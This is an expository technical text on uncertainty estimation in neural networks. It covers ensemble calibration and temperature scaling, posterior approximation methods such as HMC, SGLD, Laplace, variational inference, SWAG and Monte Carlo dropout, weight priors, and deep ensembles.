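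Wu and Gales also apply the argument at each level of confidence. A member's calibration at a given level is measured over a region of inputs, such as all those on which its confidence is 0.7. The argument works at that level only if the members are calibrated on the same region as the ensemble. The rain forecasters don't meet this condition. Each is right on 70% of the days when that forecaster says 0.7, but on 84% of the days when both say 0.7.

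If the members' regions coincide for every class and every probability, the average is also calibrated. But then the members give the same probabilities for every input, so there is no reason to average them. Wu and Gales call this case trivial and say there is still no full theoretical answer for regions that differ. The bound on overall accuracy holds even when the regions differ, because a model that is calibrated at every level of confidence is also calibrated on average.

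### Calibrating before or after averaging

These results affect whether one should apply temperature scaling before or after averaging. One option is to fit a separate temperature to each member and then average the predictions. Another, which Rahaman and Thiery call pool-then-calibrate, is to average first and fit a single temperature T to the result. This method raises each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A third option applies one shared temperature to all members before averaging, but chooses it to minimize the loss of the average.

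Rahaman and Thiery compared the first two options on CIFAR-100, using the full training set.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of those networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

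Averaging the overconfident networks lowered the ECE, while averaging the nearly calibrated ones raised it from 2.1% to 13.2%. The NLL improved both times, as it must by Jensen's inequality. The accuracy gain of 7.6 points accounts for more than half of the 13.2%, and the rest must come mainly from lower confidence where the networks disagreed.

Even the average of the unscaled networks was probably underconfident. The single networks had an accuracy of 70.8% and an ECE of 9.8%, so their average confidence was at most 80.6%, and averaging their predictions can't raise it. The ensemble's average confidence was therefore at most 2.2 points above its accuracy, too little for simple overconfidence to explain its ECE of 5.9%. Rahaman and Thiery also found that the best temperature after averaging was below 1 in all their experiments, which means that scaling raised confidence.

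Averaging can worsen calibration more when training has already made the predictions less confident. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and strong mixup, the ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for an average of four and 13.9% for fifteen, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432 over the same range. Fitting a single temperature on 50 held-out images after averaging reduced the ECE of the fifteen-network ensemble to 3.2%. Averaging also raised the ECE for SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout, two methods that get many parameter settings from one training run. In tests with mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, the ECE rose from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG and from 4.9% to 9.1% for Monte Carlo dropout.

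Wu and Gales also found that giving each network its own best temperature left the average underconfident, but whether temperatures were applied before or after averaging mattered less in their comparison. For LeNet, a small and inaccurate network, applying temperatures before averaging reduced the ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 11.6% to 3.2%, while applying one afterwards reduced it to 2.2%. For three larger networks, the ECE differed by at most 0.25 percentage points between the two orders, which is within the reported variation. Using six temperatures for different ranges of the ensemble's confidence reduced the ECE further for two of these networks, but not for the third.

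### Newer evidence from climate and joint tuning

McAfee and Barnes found the same problem in much larger ensembles. Their networks predicted the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO), an irregular cycle of warming and cooling in the tropical Pacific. Given three months of ocean temperature, heat content and wind from a climate simulation, each network predicted which of four phases the ocean would be in during each of the next 24 months. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks on different spans of simulated years.

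On new simulations of the years 1850 to 1949, each ensemble was more accurate over all lead times than any of its 100 members, but its ECE was worse than that of almost all of them. The members were already well calibrated, and averaging raised accuracy but not confidence. For forecasts up to three months ahead, the best single member had a better NLL and Brier score than the ensemble. This is consistent with Jensen's inequality, which guarantees only that the ensemble scores better than its members do on average.

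McAfee and Barnes then fitted a separate temperature to the average for each lead time. This brought the ensembles' ECE into the range of their members' and removed their disadvantage in NLL and Brier score at short lead times. The result shows that averaging can harm calibration, though the ensembles were still fairly well calibrated before the correction. The underconfidence also appeared in ensembles of ten networks trained for a single lead time, so it wasn't caused only by training one network to predict all 24 months.

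Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared a separate temperature for each network with one shared temperature chosen for the whole ensemble. The table gives the ensembles' ECE when they held out 5% of the training data to fit the temperatures.

| Task | Members | No scaling | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
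| CIFAR-10 images | 4 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| News articles | 8 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| Forest cover types | 8 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Graphs in two classes | 4 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

Separate temperatures were worse than no scaling on three of the four tasks. The shared temperature clearly helped on images. It made no difference on news articles, although the paper lists that task among the improvements. On the graphs it raised the ECE. Holding out 5% of that dataset gives only about 160 graphs, and with 1% held out the shared temperature gave an ECE of 0.084. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also chose temperatures by NLL, which doesn't guarantee a lower ECE on new data. A shared temperature is safer than separate ones, but an ensemble doesn't always need one.

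They also compared scaling every member by a shared temperature before averaging with pool-then-calibrate, which scales the average instead. The two methods gave almost identical NLL and ECE, in line with Rahaman and Thiery's results. The one practical difference is that scaling the members first can change which class has the highest average probability, while scaling the average can't.

The same reasoning applies to choices made during training. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt chose weight decay to minimize the ensemble's NLL instead of a single network's, the best value was lower on three of the four tasks. On CIFAR-10, this raised the individual networks' ECE from 0.012 to 0.013 but lowered the ensemble's from 0.009 to 0.006. On forest cover types, it reduced the error rate from 3.31% to 3.16% but raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.001 to 0.004.

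Early stopping gave more consistent results. Stopping all the networks when the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving meant training them for longer, and it lowered the ensemble's NLL and error rate on all four tasks. The individual networks generally became less calibrated. Some overconfidence in the members can therefore be useful, because averaging reduces it.

### Separate corrections for confidence and disagreement

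A single temperature can't help when an ensemble is underconfident on familiar inputs, where its members agree, and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, where they disagree too little. Heiss and colleagues' method, JUCAL (joint uncertainty calibration), uses two constants instead. If f_m is the vector of logits from member m and f̄ is the mean over the members, the new logits are

[f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)] / c₁

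JUCAL applies the softmax to each member's new logits and averages the resulting probabilities. c₁ is a temperature shared by all members, and c₂ increases or decreases their disagreement. With c₂ = 1, JUCAL reduces to scaling with a shared temperature. It searches over pairs of values for c₁ and c₂ and chooses the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data, without any retraining.

In a hypothetical example with two networks and two classes, both networks have a logit margin of 1.5 in favour of class A on a familiar input. On an unfamiliar input, their margins are 3.5 and −0.5. The correct probability of A is 0.90 for the familiar input and 0.60 for the unfamiliar one.

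| Method | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Average, then T = 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| JUCAL, c₁ = 0.68 and c₂ = 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The temperature that corrects the first probability makes the second worse. JUCAL can correct both, because c₂ has no effect where the networks agree.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models for six text classification tasks. Compared with the best calibration methods, it lowered the NLL by up to 15%. Predictions also needed to list up to 20% fewer classes to include the correct one at a given rate. In some cases, five models with JUCAL did better on both measures than as many as 50 with ordinary temperature scaling. These are the largest gains rather than typical ones, and the paper is labeled a preliminary version.

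Heiss and colleagues describe c₁ as mainly adjusting aleatoric uncertainty and c₂ as adjusting epistemic uncertainty. The fitting procedure doesn't check the two separately, because the NLL depends only on the averaged probabilities. The procedure also uses held-out data of the same kind as the training data, so the value of c₂ that works best on the few unusual examples in that set may be too small or too large for much less familiar inputs.

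## How is a probability distribution over the weights computed?

A deep ensemble gets its members from separate training runs, while a Bayesian neural network gets them from the posterior over its weights, p(θ | D). Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible for a network of useful size, so every Bayesian method either samples from it or approximates it with a simpler distribution. The methods differ in how much computation they need and in the errors they introduce.

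### Why the integral has no formula

The posterior is the likelihood times the prior, divided by

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

Computing the likelihood for one setting of θ takes a single pass through the training data. Computing p(D) and the model average is difficult because both are integrals over all the weights at once.

Some models have a formula for the posterior. For the coin with a uniform prior over its bias, it gave (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) as the probability of another head after ten heads. Arbel and colleagues explain that such formulas exist when the prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. A neural network's weights affect its output probabilities through several nonlinear layers, and no convenient prior is conjugate for such a model.

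Even one weight can be enough to lose the formula. Suppose a model's only weight w is the log-odds of success, with a standard normal prior N(0, 1), and the data are 8 successes in 10 trials. The posterior is proportional to

σ(w)⁸ (1 − σ(w))² exp(−w²/2)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The area under this curve has no simple formula, but one can evaluate the curve on a grid of points and add up the results. This gives w a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.34, and the next trial a 0.706 probability of success.

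Computing the integral on a grid is infeasible for a neural network, because 20 points per weight would require about 10¹³ evaluations for just ten weights. Sampling weights from the prior is also impractical, because almost all of the sampled networks fit the training data too badly to contribute much to the integral.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing p(D). They move repeatedly from one setting of the weights to another and, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule for choosing each move uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, in which p(D) cancels.

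The simplest version proposes small random changes to θ. These often undo each other, so 100 random steps of length 0.1 typically end about 1 unit from the start instead of 10. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which physicists devised in 1987, makes longer moves by using the gradient. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over an uneven surface. The puck's position is θ, and the height of the surface is

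U(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ)

which is the usual training loss with weight decay if the prior is Gaussian. Each weight also gets an artificial momentum r_i, and the total energy is H(θ, r) = U(θ) + ½ Σ r_i². One update has three steps:

1. Draw a new momentum for every weight from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate the puck's motion for L small steps of size ε. Each step changes r by −(ε/2)∇U(θ), then θ by εr, then r by −(ε/2)∇U(θ) again, using the new θ.
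3. Accept the final position with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), and otherwise stay at the old one.

An exact simulation would conserve energy, so step 3 would accept every move. The "leapfrog" scheme in step 2 nearly conserves it. For example, if U = θ²/2 and the simulation starts at θ = 0 with r = 1 and ε = 0.3, one step gives θ = 0.3 and r = 0.955, and the energy changes only from 0.5 to 0.501. A simpler scheme, which updates θ and r together from their old values, multiplies the energy by 1.09 at every step, and Neal shows its path spiralling outwards. As *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) explains, the acceptance step corrects for the remaining numerical error.

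HMC takes a lot of compute because every leapfrog step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which is about as much work as one epoch of training. A chain of 1,000 samples with 1,000 leapfrog steps per sample would take about as much compute as a million epochs. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a popular variant, sets the number of steps automatically.

HMC has no systematic error in the limit of an infinitely long chain, but a finite chain can miss large parts of the posterior, which for a network has many separate peaks. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar et al., 2023) re-examined three chains that another team had run for CIFAR-10 on 512 specialized processors. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary test images, but for less than 60% under some kinds of image corruption. Resampling a single chain to imitate the effect of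 chance always gave agreement above 94%. The chains therefore differed by more than sampling noise, which suggests that none of them had explored the whole posterior.

### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Welling and Teh proposed a cheaper sampler in 2011, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It estimates the gradient of U from a small batch of examples, as ordinary training does, and adds random noise to every step:

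θ ← θ − (η/2) ĝ(θ) + √η · ξ

Here ĝ is the estimated gradient scaled up to the full dataset, η is the step size, and ξ is a vector of standard normal noise. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

The noise in SGLD keeps the weights from settling at the bottom of the loss, and it is scaled so that their distribution approximates the posterior. For a loss U = hθ²/2, the posterior variance is 1/h. With exact gradients and step size η, SGLD settles at a variance of 1/(h(1 − ηh/4)), which is 11% too large when ηh is 0.4 and approaches the right value as η shrinks. The random choice of examples in each batch adds further variance. HMC's acceptance step would correct both errors, but it requires a pass over the full dataset, so SGLD usually omits it. Smaller steps reduce both errors but explore the distribution more slowly.

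### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that is already trained and fits a Gaussian around its weights. In the one-weight example, the slope of the log posterior is

8 − 10σ(w) − w

The derivative of the log posterior is zero at w = 0.90, the most probable weight, which gives a success probability of 0.71. The prior has pulled this down from the observed 0.8. The curvature at the peak, which is the negative second derivative of the log posterior, is 10 × 0.71 × 0.29 + 1, or about 3.06. A Gaussian with the same peak and curvature has a variance of 1/3.06, or about 0.33.

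The probit approximation from the analysis of ReLU networks approximates the average prediction over this Gaussian. It shrinks the log-odds from 0.90 to 0.90/√(1 + 0.33π/8), or about 0.84, which lowers the probability from 0.71 to 0.70.

The change is tiny even though w is quite uncertain. Weights within one standard deviation of the peak give probabilities from 0.58 to 0.81, but the sigmoid is nearly straight over that range, so deviations above and below the probability at the peak almost cancel. Averaging also matters little when the data already constrain the prediction. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the variance of w falls to 0.056 and averaging moves the probability only from 0.787 to 0.785.

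Averaging over the weights changes a prediction more where the data constrain it less. Suppose the model is σ(wx), all ten trials had x = 1, and we want the probability at x = 5. The most probable weight gives 0.99, while averaging gives about 0.90. The log-odds are wx, so the same uncertainty about w produces five times as much uncertainty about the log-odds as it did at x = 1.

For a network with d weights, the same recipe gives the Gaussian

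p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, A⁻¹)

where θ* is the trained solution and A is the matrix of second derivatives of U at θ*. Arbel and colleagues note that this works only if A is positive definite, so that θ* is a peak of the posterior and not a saddle point. Training may stop before reaching a peak, so implementations usually replace A with a related matrix that can't have negative curvature.

The main cost is the size of A. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of A has 10¹² entries. There are two common ways to shrink it:

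- **Kronecker factors.** This version approximates a layer's block of A by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In the example, each has only a million entries, and inverting the two separately gives the inverse of the whole block. The approximation treats inputs and output gradients as independent, and it usually ignores correlations between layers.
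- **The last layer only.** With 512 features and ten classes, the last layer has 5,120 weights, and its matrix has 26 million entries. The rest of the network stays fixed, so uncertainty about the features themselves disappears.

Prediction can also take little compute. Treating the logits as linear in the weights near θ* makes the distribution over the logits Gaussian, and the probit approximation then gives the averaged probability without sampling.

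A Laplace approximation describes the posterior around one solution, whatever the form of A. It also centres the Gaussian on the peak, even when the posterior is lopsided. In the one-weight example, the exact posterior is skewed towards larger weights, and its average prediction is 0.706. The single weight's prediction differs from this average by about 0.004, and the Laplace approximation's prediction differs by about twice as much.

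### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions q(θ) and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small KL divergence from q to the posterior. That divergence contains the unknown p(D), but Arbel and colleagues show how to get around it. For any q,

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

where

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

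Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, maximizing the evidence lower bound (ELBO) minimizes the divergence. The ELBO's first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalizes distributions far from the prior.

The usual choice of q is a mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean μ_i and standard deviation s_i and treats all weights as independent. At each training step, one draws standard normal noise ε_i, sets θ_i = μ_i + s_i ε_i, and computes the gradient of the loss at those weights. The chain rule then gives the gradients for μ_i and s_i. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this method doubles the number of parameters to learn and makes training and prediction considerably slower.

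In the one-weight example, the best Gaussian is almost indistinguishable from the exact posterior:

| Method | Centre of w | Variance of w | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable weight alone | 0.897 | 0 | 0.710 |
| Laplace | 0.897 | 0.327 | 0.698 |
| Variational Gaussian | 0.941 | 0.340 | 0.706 |
| Exact posterior, from the grid | 0.942 | 0.343 | 0.706 |

With more weights, the independence assumption causes errors. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field Gaussian gives each a variance of 0.19. If one input's logit is the sum of the two weights and another's is their difference, the approximation gives both logits a variance of 0.38, while the true variances are 3.8 and 0.2. A mean-field Gaussian can therefore make a network too certain about some inputs and too uncertain about others.

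The KL divergence also penalizes missing peaks only slightly. If the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, a Gaussian that matches one of them has a divergence of only log 2. A single Gaussian wide enough to cover both would put most of its probability in the empty space between them and usually have a much higher divergence.

IVON (improved variational online Newton), an optimizer from 2024, reduces the extra cost. It estimates the curvature in each weight from gradients that training already computes. With weights drawn from the current q, the estimate for weight i is

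ĥ_i = ĝ_i (θ_i − μ_i) / s_i²

where ĝ_i is the gradient of the average loss per example. For a loss of hθ²/2 the gradient is hθ, and the average of hθ(θ − μ)/s² is exactly h. IVON keeps a running average h_i of these estimates, divides each step in μ_i by h_i + δ, where δ is the weight decay, and sets s_i² = 1/(N(h_i + δ)) for N training examples. It stores three numbers per weight (a mean, an average gradient and a curvature), the same as Adam, the standard optimizer, and it needs one gradient per step. The distribution is still a mean-field Gaussian, so the errors from ignoring correlations and other peaks remain.

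### Does sampling give better uncertainty than variational inference?

In theory, HMC should be more accurate than a mean-field Gaussian. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two on 500 noisy observations of the curve sin(10x)x². They varied the network's width, depth and activation function, and measured coverage, the share of test points inside the model's 95% intervals. Ideal coverage is 95%, and lower coverage means the model is overconfident.

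With one hidden layer, HMC predicted the curve more accurately than the variational networks at every width and with both activation functions. But its intervals for the curve were too narrow, and the variational networks had better coverage in all cases but one. When Sheinkman and Wade trained on the middle of the range and tested on the two ends, HMC's coverage fell almost to zero. One HMC run on a network with 20 hidden units took as long as 35 variational runs, and going from one layer to six made HMC at least 15 times slower.

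When the layer had 1,000 or more sigmoid units, the variational networks' predictions returned to the prior regardless of the data. Sheinkman and Wade cite a theorem that predicts this for wide mean-field networks whose activation function is an odd function plus a constant, as the sigmoid is. ReLU does not have this form, and the ReLU networks kept fitting the data.

HMC can give narrow intervals even when the exact posterior isn't overconfident, because chains can fail to move between peaks, as Sheinkman and Wade suspect theirs did. Their prior also put the noise level close to zero, well below the true level, which could make the intervals too narrow even with perfect sampling. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports the opposite result from its own experiments, where sampling gave the most reliable uncertainty and mean-field inference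 depended more on the architecture and activation function. Which method does better seems to depend on the network and on how well the chain mixes.

### SWAG

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) starts from a trained network and continues gradient descent with a high, constant learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the solution. It saves the weights at regular intervals and fits a Gaussian to them.

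SWAG's mean is the average of the saved weights. A full covariance matrix would be too large to store, so SWAG averages two that take less memory. One is diagonal and holds each weight's variance along the training path. The other is low-rank and is computed from the last K saved sets of weights, typically about 20, so it captures some of the correlations between weights that a mean-field Gaussian leaves out. The method needs some extra training epochs and memory for roughly K + 2 copies of the network.

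SWAG's weakness is that the spread of its distribution depends partly on the learning rate. For a loss of hθ²/2, with learning rate η and gradient noise of variance g², the variance of θ settles at about ηg²/(2h). Doubling the learning rate therefore roughly doubles the variance, even though the posterior stays the same. SGLD adds noise of a size calculated to match the posterior, whereas SWAG relies on the noise from random batches, so the practitioner has to tune the learning rate.

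### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a regularization method that switches off each hidden unit with probability ρ at every training step. Normally all units are active at prediction time. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random, runs the same input through the network T times and averages the results:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σ_t p(y | x, θ_t)

Each θ_t is the trained network with a different random set of units missing. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that one can interpret this as variational inference where, under q, each group of weights is either at its trained values or zero. According to *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the method's main practical advantage is that training doesn't have to change. The only extra computation is the T passes for each prediction.

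The spread has a simple formula if dropout applies only to the last hidden layer. If unit j has output h_j(x) and its outgoing weight is w_j, the variance of the network's output is

ρ/(1 − ρ) · Σ_j w_j² h_j(x)²

Once the weights are trained, this variance depends on the dropout rate, not on the amount of data. In the one-weight example, going from 10 trials to 100 with the same success rate cut the posterior variance from 0.33 to 0.056. A dropout network trained to minimize the same average loss would have the same weights, and therefore the same spread, in both cases. The dropout rate would have to change to account for the extra data. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that the method's results depend heavily on this rate. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) noted earlier, in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, that such settings need calibrating.

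The formula also shows why the spread may not grow in a gap between training points. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each h_j(x)² is a convex function of x, and so is their weighted sum. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at one of the endpoints. The variance inside a gap therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at its edges, where there is training data.

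Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found similar behaviour in networks with two hidden layers, which this argument doesn't cover. They generated 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, left a gap in the middle, and fitted a dropout network, a Gaussian process and a small Bayesian network sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the data, while the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. In a test with two inputs, the training data surrounded an empty circle. The dropout network made large errors inside the circle, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere.

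Changing the random seed changed the dropout network's average prediction, but the spread of its predictions stayed flat. When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained with different seeds, the spread widened where data were scarce because the networks disagreed there.

The experiments used small regression problems and mainly one dropout rate, 0.15. The comparison also wasn't perfectly matched, because the dropout network used ReLU units and the Bayesian network used tanh. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method would require more experiments. Still, an interval that doesn't widen in a gap in the data misses the epistemic uncertainty it is supposed to measure.

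### What a prior on weights says about functions

All of these methods need a prior, except where a setting such as the dropout rate takes its place. The default prior is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. Arbel and colleagues say there is no theoretical evidence that it is better than the alternatives, and that it is popular because it is mathematically convenient.

A prior that seems reasonable for each weight can make the whole network's predictions extremely confident. Suppose 1,000 hidden units, each with an output of size 1, feed into a single logit, and every outgoing weight has the prior N(0, 1). The logit then has a standard deviation of √1000, or about 32, and the network's confidence on an input has an 88% prior probability of being above 99%. If each weight instead has a variance of 1/1000, the logit has a standard deviation of 1, and confidence above 99%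 is almost impossible.

With this scaling, the logit is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as the width grows. In this limit, the logits for two inputs x and x′ are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance proportional to the average of h(x)h(x′) over random hidden units. The prior over functions therefore becomes a Gaussian process, as Neal proved in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer. Later work extended this result to deep, convolutional and attention networks. The architecture and activation function thus determine which functions the prior favours, even when the weights have the same Gaussian distribution.

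People usually know more about functions than about weights. An engineer may expect a temperature curve to be smooth and to vary over hours instead of seconds, but have no expectation about the value of any particular weight. So some researchers start with a prior on functions. One way is to choose a Gaussian process with the desired properties, then adjust the prior on weights until networks sampled from that prior behave like draws from the Gaussian process. Measuring the match with the KL divergence is difficult because it requires estimating an entropy from samples, so later work used the Wasserstein distance instead. Another approach compares the network's predictions with those of a simpler reference model and penalizes unnecessary complexity.

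Priors on functions also have limitations. In a network of finite width, the hidden units depend on each other, and their distributions have heavier tails in deeper layers, so the Gaussian process is only an approximation. Replacing the network with its infinite-width limit removes that problem but often lowers accuracy. Arbel and colleagues cite one comparison in which the limit was better calibrated than finite networks but performed worse overall.

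The choice of prior matters less where there is plenty of data. In the one-weight example, the prior lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.71 after 10 trials, but only to 0.79 after 100. But a network's training data barely constrain many directions in weight space, and in those directions the posterior stays close to the prior. Changing only the shape of the weight prior may still have little effect. Sheinkman and Wade compared a Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed Student-t prior and found no considerable, systematic difference.

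### Do all the weights need to be random?

If the prior on most weights is chosen for convenience and the posterior is only approximate, the case for making every weight random is weaker. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a network could keep most of its weights fixed.

They first proved that, to predict an output with n dimensions, a sufficiently wide network needs only n random biases, placed before the last layer, to approximate any continuous conditional distribution as closely as one likes. The randomness acts as an additional input. For example, if η is standard normal noise, a fixed network that computes g(x) + s(x)η produces a Gaussian with any mean g(x) and standard deviation s(x). Other functions of x and η produce other distributions.

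The theorem is about flexibility and doesn't show that training will produce a spread that grows where data are missing, as epistemic uncertainty should. It also adds little for classifiers, since a softmax with fixed weights can already produce any set of class probabilities.

In an experiment on a small regression problem, running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on the first hidden layer alone was about seven times faster than running it on the whole network, and the intervals widened between the data points about as well. On several tabular datasets, making more weights random at first improved HMC's predictions, but the gains soon levelled off. When the test data came from a gap in the training range, adding still more random weights made predictions worse.

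On CIFAR-10, a Laplace approximation over only the input and output layers had 900 times fewer random weights than one over all layers, and a slightly better NLL. With SWAG, a distribution over the input layer and first block did better than one over the whole network, which needed 11 times as much memory.

The table gives the results for mean-field variational inference on a larger network.

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
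|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.6% | 0.189 | 78.9% | 0.933 |
| Last block and output layer | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

The network with all its weights random did worse than the ordinary network, which has no random weights. Only the network in the last row has a clearly better NLL than the ordinary network, and the input-layer version has almost the same NLL. The best subset also differed between methods. Trying several subsets and keeping the best gives an advantage over testing one fully random network, so the results are better evidence that full randomness is unnecessary than that any particular subset is superior.

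Some later methods compute a distribution over only the last layer's weights and keep the other layers fixed. Gillis and Trappenberg consider the last-layer versions of the Laplace approximation the most practical, and list a 2024 method that applies variational inference to the last layer alone. For language models, researchers can restrict the distribution to a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank set of added weights that they train while the original model stays frozen. A distribution over the last layer is the easiest to compute, but if the fixed layers pass on only information about the background of the cat-on-grass photograph, every sampled last layer has to classify the photograph by its background.

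## How do deep ensembles work, and are they Bayesian?

A deep ensemble trains every layer of each member from scratch, so its members can learn different features, unlike networks sampled from a distribution over only the last layer. The procedure makes no explicit use of a posterior, and researchers have often presented it as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Some now argue that it is Bayesian, but they disagree about in what sense.

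### The procedure

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard recipe:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and a proper scoring rule, usually the NLL, as the training loss.
2. Give M copies of the network different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
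3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with its own random order of examples.
4. Average the copies' predicted probabilities.

The recipe also has an optional step that trains each network on inputs altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. Later work often leaves this step out.

Older ensemble methods usually trained each member on a different dataset. In bagging, each member trains on a bootstrap sample of N examples drawn with replacement from the original N, so it sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. This is useful for models that would otherwise be identical. Neural networks trained with different random seeds already differ, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

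For regression, each network outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for the quantity it predicts. The average of M Gaussians is usually not Gaussian, so the recipe replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

μ* = (1/M) Σ_m μ_m

σ*² = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ*)²

The first term of the variance is the average noise variance that the members predict, and the second is their disagreement, measured by the variance of their means. Suppose two members both predict a noise variance of 9. If their means are 20 and 22, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. Farther from the data, where their means might be 50 and 90, the total is 9 + 400 = 409, and the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 20.

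A simpler method trains the networks on squared error and estimates uncertainty only from how much their predictions differ. In the first case, this would give a standard deviation of 1, although the observations vary by about 3. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 noisy points from the curve x³ and found that networks trained to predict the variance gave better uncertainty estimates.

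### Why different seeds give different functions

Suppose again that either the animal's shape or the background is enough to classify the training photographs. Gradient descent strengthens whatever already lowers the loss, so a network whose random starting weights respond to texture may come to rely on the grass in the background, while another relies on shape. Once the loss is low, the gradient is too small for either network to learn much of the other rule. But if the background is much easier to learn than shape, all the networks may end up relying on it, whatever their starting weights.

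Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how much networks trained from different seeds differ. On CIFAR-10, the weight vectors from separate runs were almost at right angles to each other. Different weights can give the same function, so they also counted the test images on which two networks chose different classes. Networks from separate runs disagreed on far more images than networks saved at different points of one run.

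They then compared separate training runs with several ways of sampling around a single solution. The table shows how much networks trained on CIFAR-10 disagreed about images of house numbers from SVHN, which none of them had seen. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the predictions are identical.

| Source of the networks | Disagreement on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
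| Steps in random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points of one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian around one solution | 0.034 |

Sampling farther from one solution could produce more disagreement, but it lowered accuracy. Networks from separate training runs had a better trade-off between accuracy and disagreement on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but they still made many of the same mistakes. Two networks with 90% accuracy and independent errors over ten classes would disagree on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues found that real pairs disagreed less than independent errors would produce.

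Both the starting weights and the order of the examples contributed to the differences, but the starting weights mattered more. The loss is high along the straight line between two solutions, but one can find a curved path between them where it stays low. The predictions change along that path even though the accuracy barely does, so many different functions fit the data about equally well.

### An approximation to the model average

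Wilson and Izmailov think deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian model average well because of this variety. The average is an integral over the predictions of different networks, so a second sample that predicts nearly the same as the first adds almost nothing new. Five networks at different peaks of the posterior may therefore estimate the integral better than hundreds of samples around one peak, even if the five describe the posterior itself poorly.

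They tested this on a small regression problem where they could approximate the exact answer with 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In the gaps between clusters of data, an ensemble of 50 networks was about as uncertain as this approximation, while mean-field variational inference was extremely overconfident. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble's predictions closer to the approximation, but drawing more variational samples made almost no difference.

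Interpreting a deep ensemble as an approximate Bayesian model average assumes a fixed prior and a posterior with most of its probability near the solutions that training finds. It also assumes that averaging the networks equally is accurate enough. The exact model average weights each peak of the posterior by its probability, but an ensemble weights it by the number of training runs that reach it.

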